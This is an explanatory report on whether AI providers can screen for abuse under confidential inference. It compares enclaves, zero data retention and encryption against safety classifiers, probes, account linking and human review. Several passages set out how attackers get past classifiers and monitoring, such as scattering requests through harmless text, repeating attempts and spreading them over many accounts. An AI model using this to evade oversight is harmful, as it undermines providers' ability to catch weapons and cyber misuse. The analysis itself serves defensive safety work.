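# Confidential inference and misuse monitoring: can an AI provider screen for abuse in prompts it cannot read?

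## What hides a prompt from the company that runs the model?

Confidential inference is a way of running an AI model on a company's machines so that the company's staff and ordinary systems cannot read what users send or what the model answers. Much of the demand comes from businesses that handle confidential information. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the restrictions that JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs put on chatbots, and concerns in healthcare about American privacy law.

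Keeping prompts confidential can conflict with monitoring for misuse. AI companies run safety classifiers, models that label prompts and answers as harmful or harmless, to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, weapons or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). These classifiers must be able to read the text they label. Whether a company can screen for abuse in prompts it cannot read depends a good deal on what "cannot read" means, and companies use similar words for very different arrangements.

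The provider is the company that runs the model. The customer is a business that buys access to the model. The users are the customer's staff or clients. The cloud operator owns the machines and is often a different company from the provider.

### One request and its readers

When a paralegal pastes a client's contract into her firm's AI tool and asks for a summary, the tool sends the request over TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, so someone tapping the network can't read it. TLS ends at the provider's servers, where software decrypts the request, checks the account and perhaps runs a safety classifier. The software then splits the text into tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) and sends them to graphics processors (GPUs), which produce the answer one token at a time. The answer goes back over TLS, and the provider usually stores a copy of the exchange.

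Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* divides this journey into three states: data in transit, data at rest and data in use. Encryption has long covered the first two, but not the third. While the model runs, the contract, the answer and the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results from processing the conversation, all sit unencrypted in memory.

In an ordinary AI service, several parties can gain access to a prompt. The cloud operator's hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among many tenants, can read the memory of an ordinary virtual machine. The provider's software must read the prompt to answer it. The provider's staff can read what that software writes to logs, and OpenAI by default keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. An attacker can get whatever the compromised account or server could reach. A court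 or government can demand what the provider holds, in some cases even when the data is stored in another country, as Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpliTEE*.

Which company processes a customer's data also depends on the service used to reach the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, for requests to its own API. For the same models on Amazon Bedrock, the processor is Amazon.

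### Degrees of hiding

Five kinds of protection are on offer or under development, and they differ in what the customer has to rely on.

| Protection | Privacy rests on | What can read the text during processing | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-training promise | Contract | Provider's software, cloud operator | Stored text, often for weeks |
| Zero data retention | Contract | Provider's software, cloud operator | No text, with exceptions |
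| Customer-managed keys | Contract, plus encryption of stored copies | Provider's software, cloud operator | Encrypted text, readable until the customer withdraws the key |
| Enclave | Hardware | The code inside the enclave | Whatever that code lets out |
| Computing on encrypted or split data | Mathematics | No single outside party | Ciphertext or random-looking shares |

A promise not to train on prompts is the weakest protection, because it limits one use of the text without hiding it from the provider. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in, but it still keeps logs for 30 days.

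Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contractual promise not to keep prompts and outputs once the provider has answered the request. Providers grant it case by case and make exceptions. At OpenAI, ZDR doesn't cover features that need to store data, such as saved conversations and uploaded files. If a scan flags an image as possible CSAM, the company keeps the image for manual review, even under ZDR. It also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers, with notice, and in one variant its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under ZDR, and requires limited retention for what it calls Covered Models.

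With customer-managed keys, the provider stores text but encrypts it with the help of a key that the customer controls and can withdraw. OpenAI generates a data key and encrypts the text with it. It then has the customer's key service encrypt the data key under a master key that OpenAI never sees, and stores the encrypted data key beside the text. To read the text again, OpenAI's software sends the encrypted data key to the customer's service, which decrypts it and returns it so that the software can decrypt the text. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* says the software holds data keys in memory to save time, so revoking the master key typically takes up to an hour to take effect.

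Customer-managed keys let the customer cut off access to stored data and give some protection against stolen disks. They don't hide prompts from the provider's running software, which must decrypt the text to use it. Whether they belong above zero data retention (ZDR) in the ranking is debatable. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* covers only certain data at rest, and on the company's developer platform a workspace with a key attached must retain data. The customer therefore controls a copy that would mostly not exist under ZDR.

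These three measures, unlike the next two, still let the provider's software read the paralegal's full contract while processing the request and run any classifier the provider chooses on it.

### Inside an enclave

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a machine that the hardware seals off so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 design paper by the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, is the main public account of how to build an AI service on an enclave. It assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the storage.

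The first protection is isolation. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that it generates itself and never gives to software, so the host's operating system and hypervisor can read only ciphertext. The hardware also disables breakpoints, traces and similar debugging tools, which an operator could otherwise use to watch the program run. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found TDX much easier to work with than SGX, but TDX requires the user to trust an entire operating system inside the virtual machine, while SGX needs only a thin library.

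As the enclave starts, the hardware measures it by computing hashes of the boot process, the operating system and the program. A hash is a short value that changes if anyone alters the input.

The next step is attestation, in which the hardware puts the fingerprints into a document and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The paralegal's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the code it expects. This only helps if someone knows what the expected code does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the provider alone builds the program, the customer cannot rule out a hidden function that leaks data. They prefer open source code with a reproducible build, so that anyone can compile it and get the same fingerprint.

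The attestation document also carries a new public key, generated inside the enclave. The paralegal's software encrypts the contract to that key, so the provider's front-end servers carry text they cannot read. If the client's encryption instead ends at an ordinary server, which then passes the prompt into the enclave, the company hosting the service can read everything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe this variant, which can still protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

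Inside the enclave, the program decrypts the contract, runs the model on it, encrypts the summary and sends it out through a single predefined channel. Enclaves are fast because the model works on unencrypted text.

The remaining difficulty is the GPU, which is separate from the sealed processor and connected to it by a cable or circuit board. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with its own confidential mode. The usual arrangement has two enclaves, one on the processor and one on the GPU. The processor's enclave decrypts the prompt and re-encrypts it before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it again. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 does not encrypt its own main memory, and the direct links between several H100s carry data unprotected. A model too big for one GPU therefore has to send traffic between GPUs through the processor. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the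 direct links between GPUs.

In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Stanford researchers Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a prototype of the whole chain. The client exchanged keys with the enclave, checked both the AMD processor and the H100, and only then sent the encrypted prompt. The checks took two to six seconds at the start of each chat, and encrypting the messages added milliseconds. They acknowledge that the user must always trust the chip makers and their firmware. In their demonstration, the user also had to trust Microsoft, because its Azure cloud ran closed-source code inside the virtual machine.

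An enclave therefore mostly shifts trust elsewhere rather than removing the need for it. The industry consortium whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt aims only to ensure that attacks that read the memory are not "economically or logically viable," and researchers have broken enclave hardware more than once. Providers still have their own reason to use enclaves, because the sealed memory that hides a prompt from the provider can also hide the provider's model weights from a thief. The design paper cites a recommendation from the research institute RAND to use confidential computing to protect the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

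Some researchers try to provide enclave privacy without confidential GPUs by splitting the work between an enclave and an ordinary GPU. The enclave holds *E*, the model's numerical representation of the prompt, adds a random mask *M*, and sends only *E* + *M* to the GPU. The GPU multiplies this by the weights *W* and returns *EW* + *MW*. The enclave then subtracts *MW*, which it has obtained separately, to get the true result, *EW*. Without the mask, an attack trained by Batan Arachchige and colleagues rebuilt prompts with almost 80% accuracy. Their split design ran a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, nearly twice as fast as inference entirely inside a TDX processor enclave.

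### What enclaves cost

Few providers would seal off a model if doing so halved its speed. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly show much smaller losses, but the results differ. Two of the most recent sets are in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla (2026), and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid (2026).

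| Measured by | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors, SGX or TDX | Llama2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Under 10% in tuned set-ups |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B | 4–8% |
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 3-billion-parameter model | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 32-billion-parameter model | 0.3% |
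| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 (Blackwell), stock software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | About 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% |

(Wang and colleagues themselves give 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the slower, confidential speed. The table divides by the ordinary speed, as Asad and Grunseid do.)

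The same protection reduced performance by 1% in one test and 39% in another. Asad and Grunseid traced the loss by running each test twice on one machine, with confidential mode on and off. The delay comes from traffic to and from the GPU, whose arithmetic hardly slows down. Each instruction that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel, and a common serving program sends about 185 instructions for each step that produces a token. On a 9-billion-parameter model, this added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step. Stock software also makes the GPU wait while each finished token travels back. Bundling the instructions and moving the token traffic into the background removed nearly all of the loss.

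A fixed delay per step is a smaller share of a longer step, so bigger models and bigger batches of requests should slow down less. *EnclaveX* (2026) found this pattern on the newer H200 with Llama-3.1-8B, and Chrapek and colleagues' figures fall in the same way. The Mozilla results fit less well, because the larger model lost more performance. It also took 28% longer to produce its first token, against 22% for the smaller one. Wang and colleagues cannot say why because they did not profile the hardware. They advise setting aside 15–25% extra capacity. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, so their 1% figure calls for some caution, although they also reported the 39%.

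On eight B200s, the enclave reduced performance by about 14% when the model generated short answers of 256 tokens, but only by a low single-digit percentage when it generated 2,048. A safety classifier processes a lot of text and generates very little, so one large enough to need several GPUs might well lose a larger share of its performance to the enclave than the model it monitors.

### Hiding by mathematics

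Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows computation on data without decrypting it. The user encrypts a prompt *x* and sends Enc(*x*). The provider applies its model *f* to the ciphertext and returns an encrypted *f*(*x*), which only the user can decrypt. This works even if the chip maker is dishonest. But HE is slow, with an overhead that Chrapek and colleagues put at up to 10,000 times, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic dismissed it in a footnote as not yet mature enough for AI inference. With HE alone, the user also cannot verify that the provider ran the right computation.

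Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. In a simple version, the user splits each number in the encoded prompt into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and sends one share to each of two servers. Neither share reveals anything on its own. Each server can add shares by itself, but the servers must exchange messages for most other operations, and running a language model requires a great many of these exchanges. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) collects published figures of about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and of up to 285 gigabytes of traffic in one system. The prompt stays secret only if the servers don't pool their shares.

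A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It cannot replace the other two methods, because it does not run a model on hidden text, but it can show that a computation was done correctly. In principle, a user could prove that a particular safety classifier had labeled her prompt harmless, and the provider could check the proof without seeing the prompt.

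### No employee, or no software?

In August 2026, OpenAI told customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* that under zero data retention their content "is not available to OpenAI personnel for review", apart from images flagged as possible CSAM. It also said that automated safety systems evaluate each interaction. The restriction applies to employees, so it is compatible with software reading every word.

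That may be enough for a customer worried about a curious engineer. A hacked server or a court order is a greater concern, because an update could make software that reads text for one purpose use it for another or start saving it, with no change visible from outside.

Strictly speaking, only homomorphic encryption (HE) and multi-party computation (MPC) support the much stronger claim that none of the provider's software can read the prompt. In an enclave, code that the provider may well have written does read the paralegal's contract, but attestation identifies that code, and the provider learns only what the code outputs.

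A provider's classifiers work as before under the weaker claim, but under the stronger one, a classifier on the provider's ordinary servers receives only ciphertext, which it cannot label. To screen prompts, the provider must then run the classifier inside the enclave, use one that works on encrypted text, or run it on the user's device before the prompt is sent.

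## Which misuse checks need someone to read or keep prompts?

Providers use classifiers to label requests as they arrive. They also analyze stored traffic, link accounts that belong to the same people, have staff read flagged conversations, suspend accounts, investigate organized campaigns, and retrain classifiers on the cases they missed. Some of this work requires the text for a fraction of a second, some requires it for weeks, and a few of the checks can continue without it.

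Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how one provider combines these checks. It covers models that might significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic assumes that such a person would need "dozens of queries" over weeks or months, and would probably need a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the model's safeguards. Real-time classifiers block harmful exchanges, and slower ones search the traffic afterwards for jailbreaks that worked. Anthropic also pays up to $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys. Neither measure involves reading a customer's prompts. Customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would block can apply for an exemption, and staff vet the applicants.

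### The text for a moment

A real-time classifier needs the text only while the model is handling it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a check that compares hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, and this check also needs the image only while the model is handling it. Zero data retention (ZDR) and customer-managed keys don't interfere with either check, but enclaves and homomorphic encryption (HE) do.

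Classifiers now need to see more of the conversation than they used to. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the prompt and another that read the answer on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) found that attackers could get past both by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in terms that made sense only beside the prompt. Their replacement reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. In tests by red-teamers, people a company asks to attack its own system, it had less than half as many serious failures per attempt as the earlier system. Any private design that screens only prompts would have part of the earlier system's weakness.

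The new classifiers that need the least computation use a language model's activations instead of text. Activations are long lists of intermediate numbers that the model produces as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a harm score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a simple probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. In their final system, a probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then uses both scores to determine whether to block the exchange.

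Probes read the model's activations, so they have to run where the model runs. Sending activations to a monitor outside the enclave would be unsafe, because an attacker might reconstruct the prompt from them, as Batan Arachchige and colleagues did from similar numbers.

### How well the filters work

In tests before release, the classifiers in the 2025 safeguards report blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that used known jailbreaks to disguise 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had gotten a model to give detailed answers in earlier testing.

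A filter that refused everything would score even better, so a filter's refusal rate on ordinary traffic matters as much as its score. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of them, or one in 2,000. That figure includes any requests that deserved refusal, so the rate of false refusals can't be higher. The first published version of these classifiers refused 0.38%, but the version they used for comparison already refused only 0.073%.

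The bigger gain was in computation, where the new system needs 3.5% as much as the comparison version. The first version added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. If the comparison version added about the same, the new system adds less than 1%.

It is less certain how much harder the new system is to break. A serious failure here means a technique that draws detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Red-teamers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older version. At the older version's rate, they would have found three or four, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck.

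Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report the newest figures, which concern cyberattacks, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built a probe for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in long records of AI agents at work. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the same passages as text, caught 72.7%. At this setting, the probe also flagged 5.44% of the harmless records in a difficult test set and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A stricter setting lowered the share of coding sessions flagged to 0.09%, but it also lowered detection from 78.7% to 67.6% on a separate set of single harmful requests. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by 0.6% when it had its own GPU and by 4.8% when it shared one.

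These false-alarm rates may not hold for the most capable models, because providers accept more false alarms on them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company widened Fable 5's "safety margin", so its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5. The classifiers on its successor, Fable 5.1, raise fewer false alarms, but Anthropic still expects them to trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

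### Three hundred attempts

Suppose that a filter misses 0.5% of harmful attempts, and that each attempt has the same chance of getting through whatever happened to the others. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.995^300, about 22%. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%.

The attacker's chances pass 50% at the 139th attempt.

Real attempts are not independent. Near-copies of a prompt tend to fail for the same reason, which helps the provider, but an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. The general pattern still appears in data from Alfano and colleagues, who replayed an automated attacker's attempts on Beam, covering 88 kinds of harmful behavior. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 8.27% to 0.56%, a factor of about 15, but the number of behaviors for which at least one attack succeeded fell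 only from 77 to 16, a factor of about five. Because the attacks were replayed, the attacker could not adapt to the probe.

A successful attempt may yield only one answer, and someone trying to make a weapon is thought to need dozens. At a miss rate of 0.5%, each answer takes 200 attempts on average, unless the attacker finds a trick that works on one question after another. Such tricks are hard to find. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran against earlier classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, and each of them needed at least 33 hours.

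The 300 attempts also leave a record, because the filter blocks about 298 of them. If the provider suspends an account at its tenth flag, the chance that an attempt gets through before then is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%. If the attacker spreads the attempts over thirty accounts, ten on each, the chance returns to 78%. A provider that wants to stop repeated attempts must therefore count flags per account and recognize accounts that belong to the same attacker.

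A provider can count flags without storing any text, as long as it keeps the verdicts and can link them to an identity. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives attacks that send hundreds of slight variations on a prompt as one reason for keeping text for 30 days. A provider could probably do much of the detection of such attacks by counting verdicts.

### Misuse that no single request shows

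Counting flagged exchanges does not detect misuse that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps with Claude and then used Claude to play the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent or received about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app. According to Anthropic, the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", so even a perfect classifier that looked at one exchange at a time would have missed it.

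In another case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for ways around European trade controls. The work included finding suppliers, drafting requests for quotes and preparing tender documents, which any purchasing department does. But some of the internal briefings the manager wrote with Claude stated the purpose openly, and someone who read them would recognize the supplier searches as part of an effort to evade the controls.

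Spreading misuse across many accounts can also hide it. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in a campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, who collected Claude's written-out reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 900 exchanges a day, which would be unremarkable for a business.

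OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same problem in cyberattacks. Its threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful whole. OpenAI therefore assesses the risk of whole operations and campaigns as well as single answers.

A provider usually finds such patterns by analyzing stored traffic. Anthropic uses a method it calls hierarchical summarization, which first summarizes each interaction and then checks an account's summaries for signs of misuse. Offline classifiers can also be larger, slower and more thorough than those that must finish before a user gets an answer. For example, to label the training data for their probe, Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each complete conversation into parts and then work through a series of policy questions about each part. Each label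 required several calls to the model, which would be too slow for most users to wait for.

Zero data retention (ZDR) mostly rules out this kind of analysis. Customer-managed keys allow it until the customer withdraws the key. An enclave prevents it unless the code inside keeps text or summaries and can compare them later.

Anthropic selected these cases itself, and it argues in the same publication that safe access to its strongest biology capabilities requires some data retention. Outsiders can't check what it found in its customers' text. Its account of the dating network also suggests that an operation can sometimes be stopped without stored text. Most of the studio's accounts ran through known proxy networks, and Anthropic notes that its general checks for account abuse often shut such accounts down. But investigators needed the conversations to understand what the studio was doing with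 the accounts.

### Who is asking

ZDR, customer-managed keys, enclaves and encryption all apply to what a customer writes. None of them by itself hides who the customer is, how it pays, where it connects from or how many requests it sends, so providers can use this information to link accounts. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses, and a provider can look for all three without reading a prompt. But a provider needs the text, or some fingerprint of it, to link accounts by wording, such as when the same unusual instruction appears in thousands of them.

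A user's identity also helps a provider judge what a request means. A hired security tester and a criminal may ask for exactly the same help breaking into a network. Anthropic writes that the two cases differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorization. Fable 5's classifiers are therefore meant to block such requests from everyone until Anthropic has better ways to recognize trustworthy users. OpenAI adjusts its checks to the account. If it judges a user to be high risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and OpenAI's monitoring systems look at more context.

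To suspend an account, the provider needs to identify the user and have a reason. A verdict can supply the reason, so the provider can still suspend accounts if an enclave releases verdicts to it. With homomorphic encryption (HE) alone, the provider can't read even the verdict, so it learns nothing it could act on.

Suspending accounts often only slows abusers down. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba case, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Abusers can also use stolen credentials. One group of extortionists took an AI access key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. During that time, the provider's records would have linked the attacks to a legitimate customer.

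### When people have to read

Human review requires stored text and someone with permission to open it. Anthropic says that its staff cannot by default read the text it retains for its most capable models. It says a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it.

The biology cases in Anthropic's threat report show why a classifier's verdict may not be enough. In two of them, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms, mostly for medical purposes. The classifiers, which Anthropic had designed to keep beginners away from known weapons, let nearly all of the work through. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably tell from highly technical text whether a researcher means harm. Its investigators looked instead at the institution, the funding and the researchers' instructions, including one researcher's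 request that Claude keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports.

Investigations of organized campaigns depend most on reading and keeping prompts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the steps as detecting suspicious activity, reviewing it, working out who is behind it, banning the accounts and strengthening the safeguards. Reviewing the activity and working out who is behind it require stored text, identities and skilled readers.

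One investigation shows how ZDR limits what a provider can learn about misuse. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus. The block required no stored text. Anthropic then investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform used a ZDR service to hide their content. But its developers used Claude for their own programming outside that service, and much of what Anthropic reports about the platform concerns this programming. A more careful operator would have left much less to find. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through ZDR partners.

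Such investigations also expose the activity of people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Learning from missed cases

A provider needs examples of what a classifier missed to retrain it. In a test for the safeguards report, Anthropic divided about 16,000 red-teamers' prompts by date. It had language models write variations on the earlier attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days.

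Retraining a classifier quickly can increase false alarms. On one set of difficult but harmless biology questions, the share that the retrained classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. False alarms also rose in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline. A retrained classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

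The examples in both cases came from people who had set out to break the system and handed over their results. No form of confidential inference would have stopped them from doing so. But a provider that keeps no customer text loses the chance to discover misses that nobody reports.

A provider that cannot read or keep prompts also loses realistic training material. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on 52,387 conversations, more than half of which came from real deployments. Harmful passages in those conversations were harder to classify than harmful passages in the ones the researchers had generated. A provider that had to rely on generated attacks would risk training and testing its classifiers on the easier cases. A promise not to train on customer data could have a similar effect if it covers safety classifiers as well as the main model.

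### Functions and needs

| Function | Text during the request | Text kept afterwards | Identity | Human reader | Effect of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifier | Yes | No | No | No | Must move inside an enclave; ordinary classifiers fail on encrypted text |
| Delayed analysis of stored traffic | No | Yes, for days or weeks | To find patterns in an account | No | ZDR ends it; so does an enclave, unless its code keeps text or summaries |
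| Linking of accounts | No | Only for links based on wording | Yes | No | Links based on payment, connection and volume survive |
| Human review | No | Yes, at least flagged text | Often | Yes | ZDR ends most of it; so does an enclave, unless its code releases flagged text |
| Suspension of accounts | No | No, a verdict can be enough | Yes | For unclear cases | Survives wherever a verdict reaches the provider |
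| Investigation of organized campaigns | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | ZDR and anything stronger leave mainly account data and outside reports |
| Retraining on missed cases | No | Yes, examples of misses | No | To confirm difficult cases | Reported attacks remain available; unreported ones stay hidden |
| Jailbreak bounties and outside intelligence | No | No | No | Yes, for the reports | None |

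## What do private AI services already in use do about abuse?

Consumers have been able to use AI models inside sealed servers since 2024, and businesses can now buy similar services. The companies running these services mostly deal with abuse by limiting how much each user can ask and what the service can do. Meta also runs a safety model inside its sealed servers. Apple and Cohere don't describe any screening for abuse in their security overviews.

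### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. PCC's original servers, called nodes, run a cut-down version of the iPhone's operating system on Apple's own chips. Apple seals each of these nodes as a whole, whereas the enclaves described earlier seal off part of someone else's machine.

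The user's device checks that a node runs software Apple has listed publicly before encrypting the prompt to that node's key. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the load balancers and other supporting machines don't have the key. The nodes have no remote shell through which staff could log in, and they delete the user's data after answering.

Very little leaves a node, because Apple left out general-purpose logging and allows only records whose format it has fixed and audited in advance. A program called splunkloggingd, whose source code Apple has published, filters these records before they leave.

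Apple's overview doesn't describe a classifier that looks for abuse, or any way for its verdicts to reach Apple. In the overview, Apple promises that PCC uses the data only to perform "the operations requested by the user". A guardrail that blocks a harmful answer might be consistent with that promise, because it is part of producing the answer. A report to Apple's staff about what the user asked would be much harder to reconcile with it. In June 2026, Apple wrote that its newest models come with "language-specific guardrail models", but didn't say whether these run on the nodes, on users' devices or somewhere else.

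Sparse records also make it harder to notice changes in how people use a service. The security firm Trail of Bits warned in *PCC*, a 2024 commentary based only on Apple's announcement, that Apple's model teams might not be able to tell from metrics meant for keeping servers running when requests no longer resemble the training data. A new jailbreak spreading among users would probably be just as hard to detect.

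Apple pays outsiders to look for weaknesses in Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists rewards of up to $1 million for a remote attack on users' request data. The published categories all concern breaches of privacy and security, not tricking the model into a harmful answer. Apple could presumably pay for jailbreaks too, as Anthropic does, without weakening PCC.

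### Google, Meta, Confer and Cohere

Google introduced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google promises that the data is unavailable to anyone but the user, and that none of it leaves the protected environment "without explicit user intent or action". Read strictly, these promises would prevent the system from forwarding a flagged prompt to a reviewer. It is less clear whether they would prevent it from sending only a verdict, such as "cyberattack, high severity", which contains none of the user's words but describes what the user did.

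Meta's Private Processing offers AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries, without letting Meta or WhatsApp read the messages. To check whether the summaries comply with its standards, Meta runs a model called the Output Guard in an enclave. Such a guard can block a summary that violates the standards without anyone at Meta finding out. But unless it also reports its verdicts, it doesn't help Meta find people who repeatedly try to abuse the service.

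Confer is a general chat service from Moxie Marlinspike, a co-founder of the messaging app Signal. It runs open-weight models (ones anyone can download) inside an enclave, and it encrypts saved chats with keys that stay with the user. The company therefore cannot read saved conversations to look for misuse. Any check on a prompt has to happen inside the enclave, on the user's device or through the model's own refusals.

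Cohere sells businesses a service called Model Vault Encrypted. It uses the paired processor and GPU enclaves described earlier, so neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read the requests. They may still be able to see when each request arrives, how large it is and which model it calls.

Cohere's *Security Model* lists the threats the design does and doesn't address, such as a dishonest insider, a hacked host machine and tampered code. All are threats to the customer. The document doesn't mention misuse by the customer, a safety classifier or a verdict that leaves the enclave.

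Cohere still knows which business uses each vault, because each one serves a single customer, even if it can't tell what that business asks. Whoever operates the infrastructure can also stop the enclave from running. If the victim of an attack complained to Cohere with convincing evidence, the operator could shut off the service without anyone reading a prompt.

### Hiding the sender as well

Apple tries not to know whose request a node is answering, and it uses two features to do this.

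The first is a relay, run by an outside company such as Cloudflare or Fastly. The relay sees the network address a request came from but can't read the request, which is encrypted. It passes the request on to Apple, which can process it but sees only the relay's address. This works as long as the two companies don't pool what they know.

The second feature replaces the account login. Most AI services check an account or an access key with every request, which ties each prompt to a customer. Apple's devices show anonymous tokens instead. Two research groups took Apple's software apart to see how the tokens work: Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, and Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*. A request goes through these steps:

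1. The device identifies itself to Apple's identity service, which checks that it is entitled to use PCC. This step does not go through the relay.
2. The identity service signs a long-lived token for the device without seeing the token itself.
3. Through the relay, the device shows the long-lived token to a separate token service, which signs a batch of single-use tokens in the same blind way. Zhou and colleagues found that a Mac tries to keep about 50 in stock.
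4. For each prompt, the device attaches one single-use token that Apple's gateway can read. It encrypts the prompt and the long-lived token together so that only a node can open them.
5. The gateway checks the single-use token and passes the request to a node, which decrypts the prompt and answers it.

Signing something without seeing it is possible because of a method called a blind signature. The signer has a public key, made up of the numbers *N* and *e*, and a secret number *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number (modulo *N*). The device turns its token into a number *m*, picks a random number *r*, and sends the signer *m*·*r*^*e*. The signer raises this to the power *d* and returns

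(*m*·*r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d*·*r* (mod *N*).

The device divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, a valid signature on *m*. The signer saw only *m*·*r*^*e*. For any token presented later, some value of *r* would have produced that number, so the signer can't work out which device it signed the token for.

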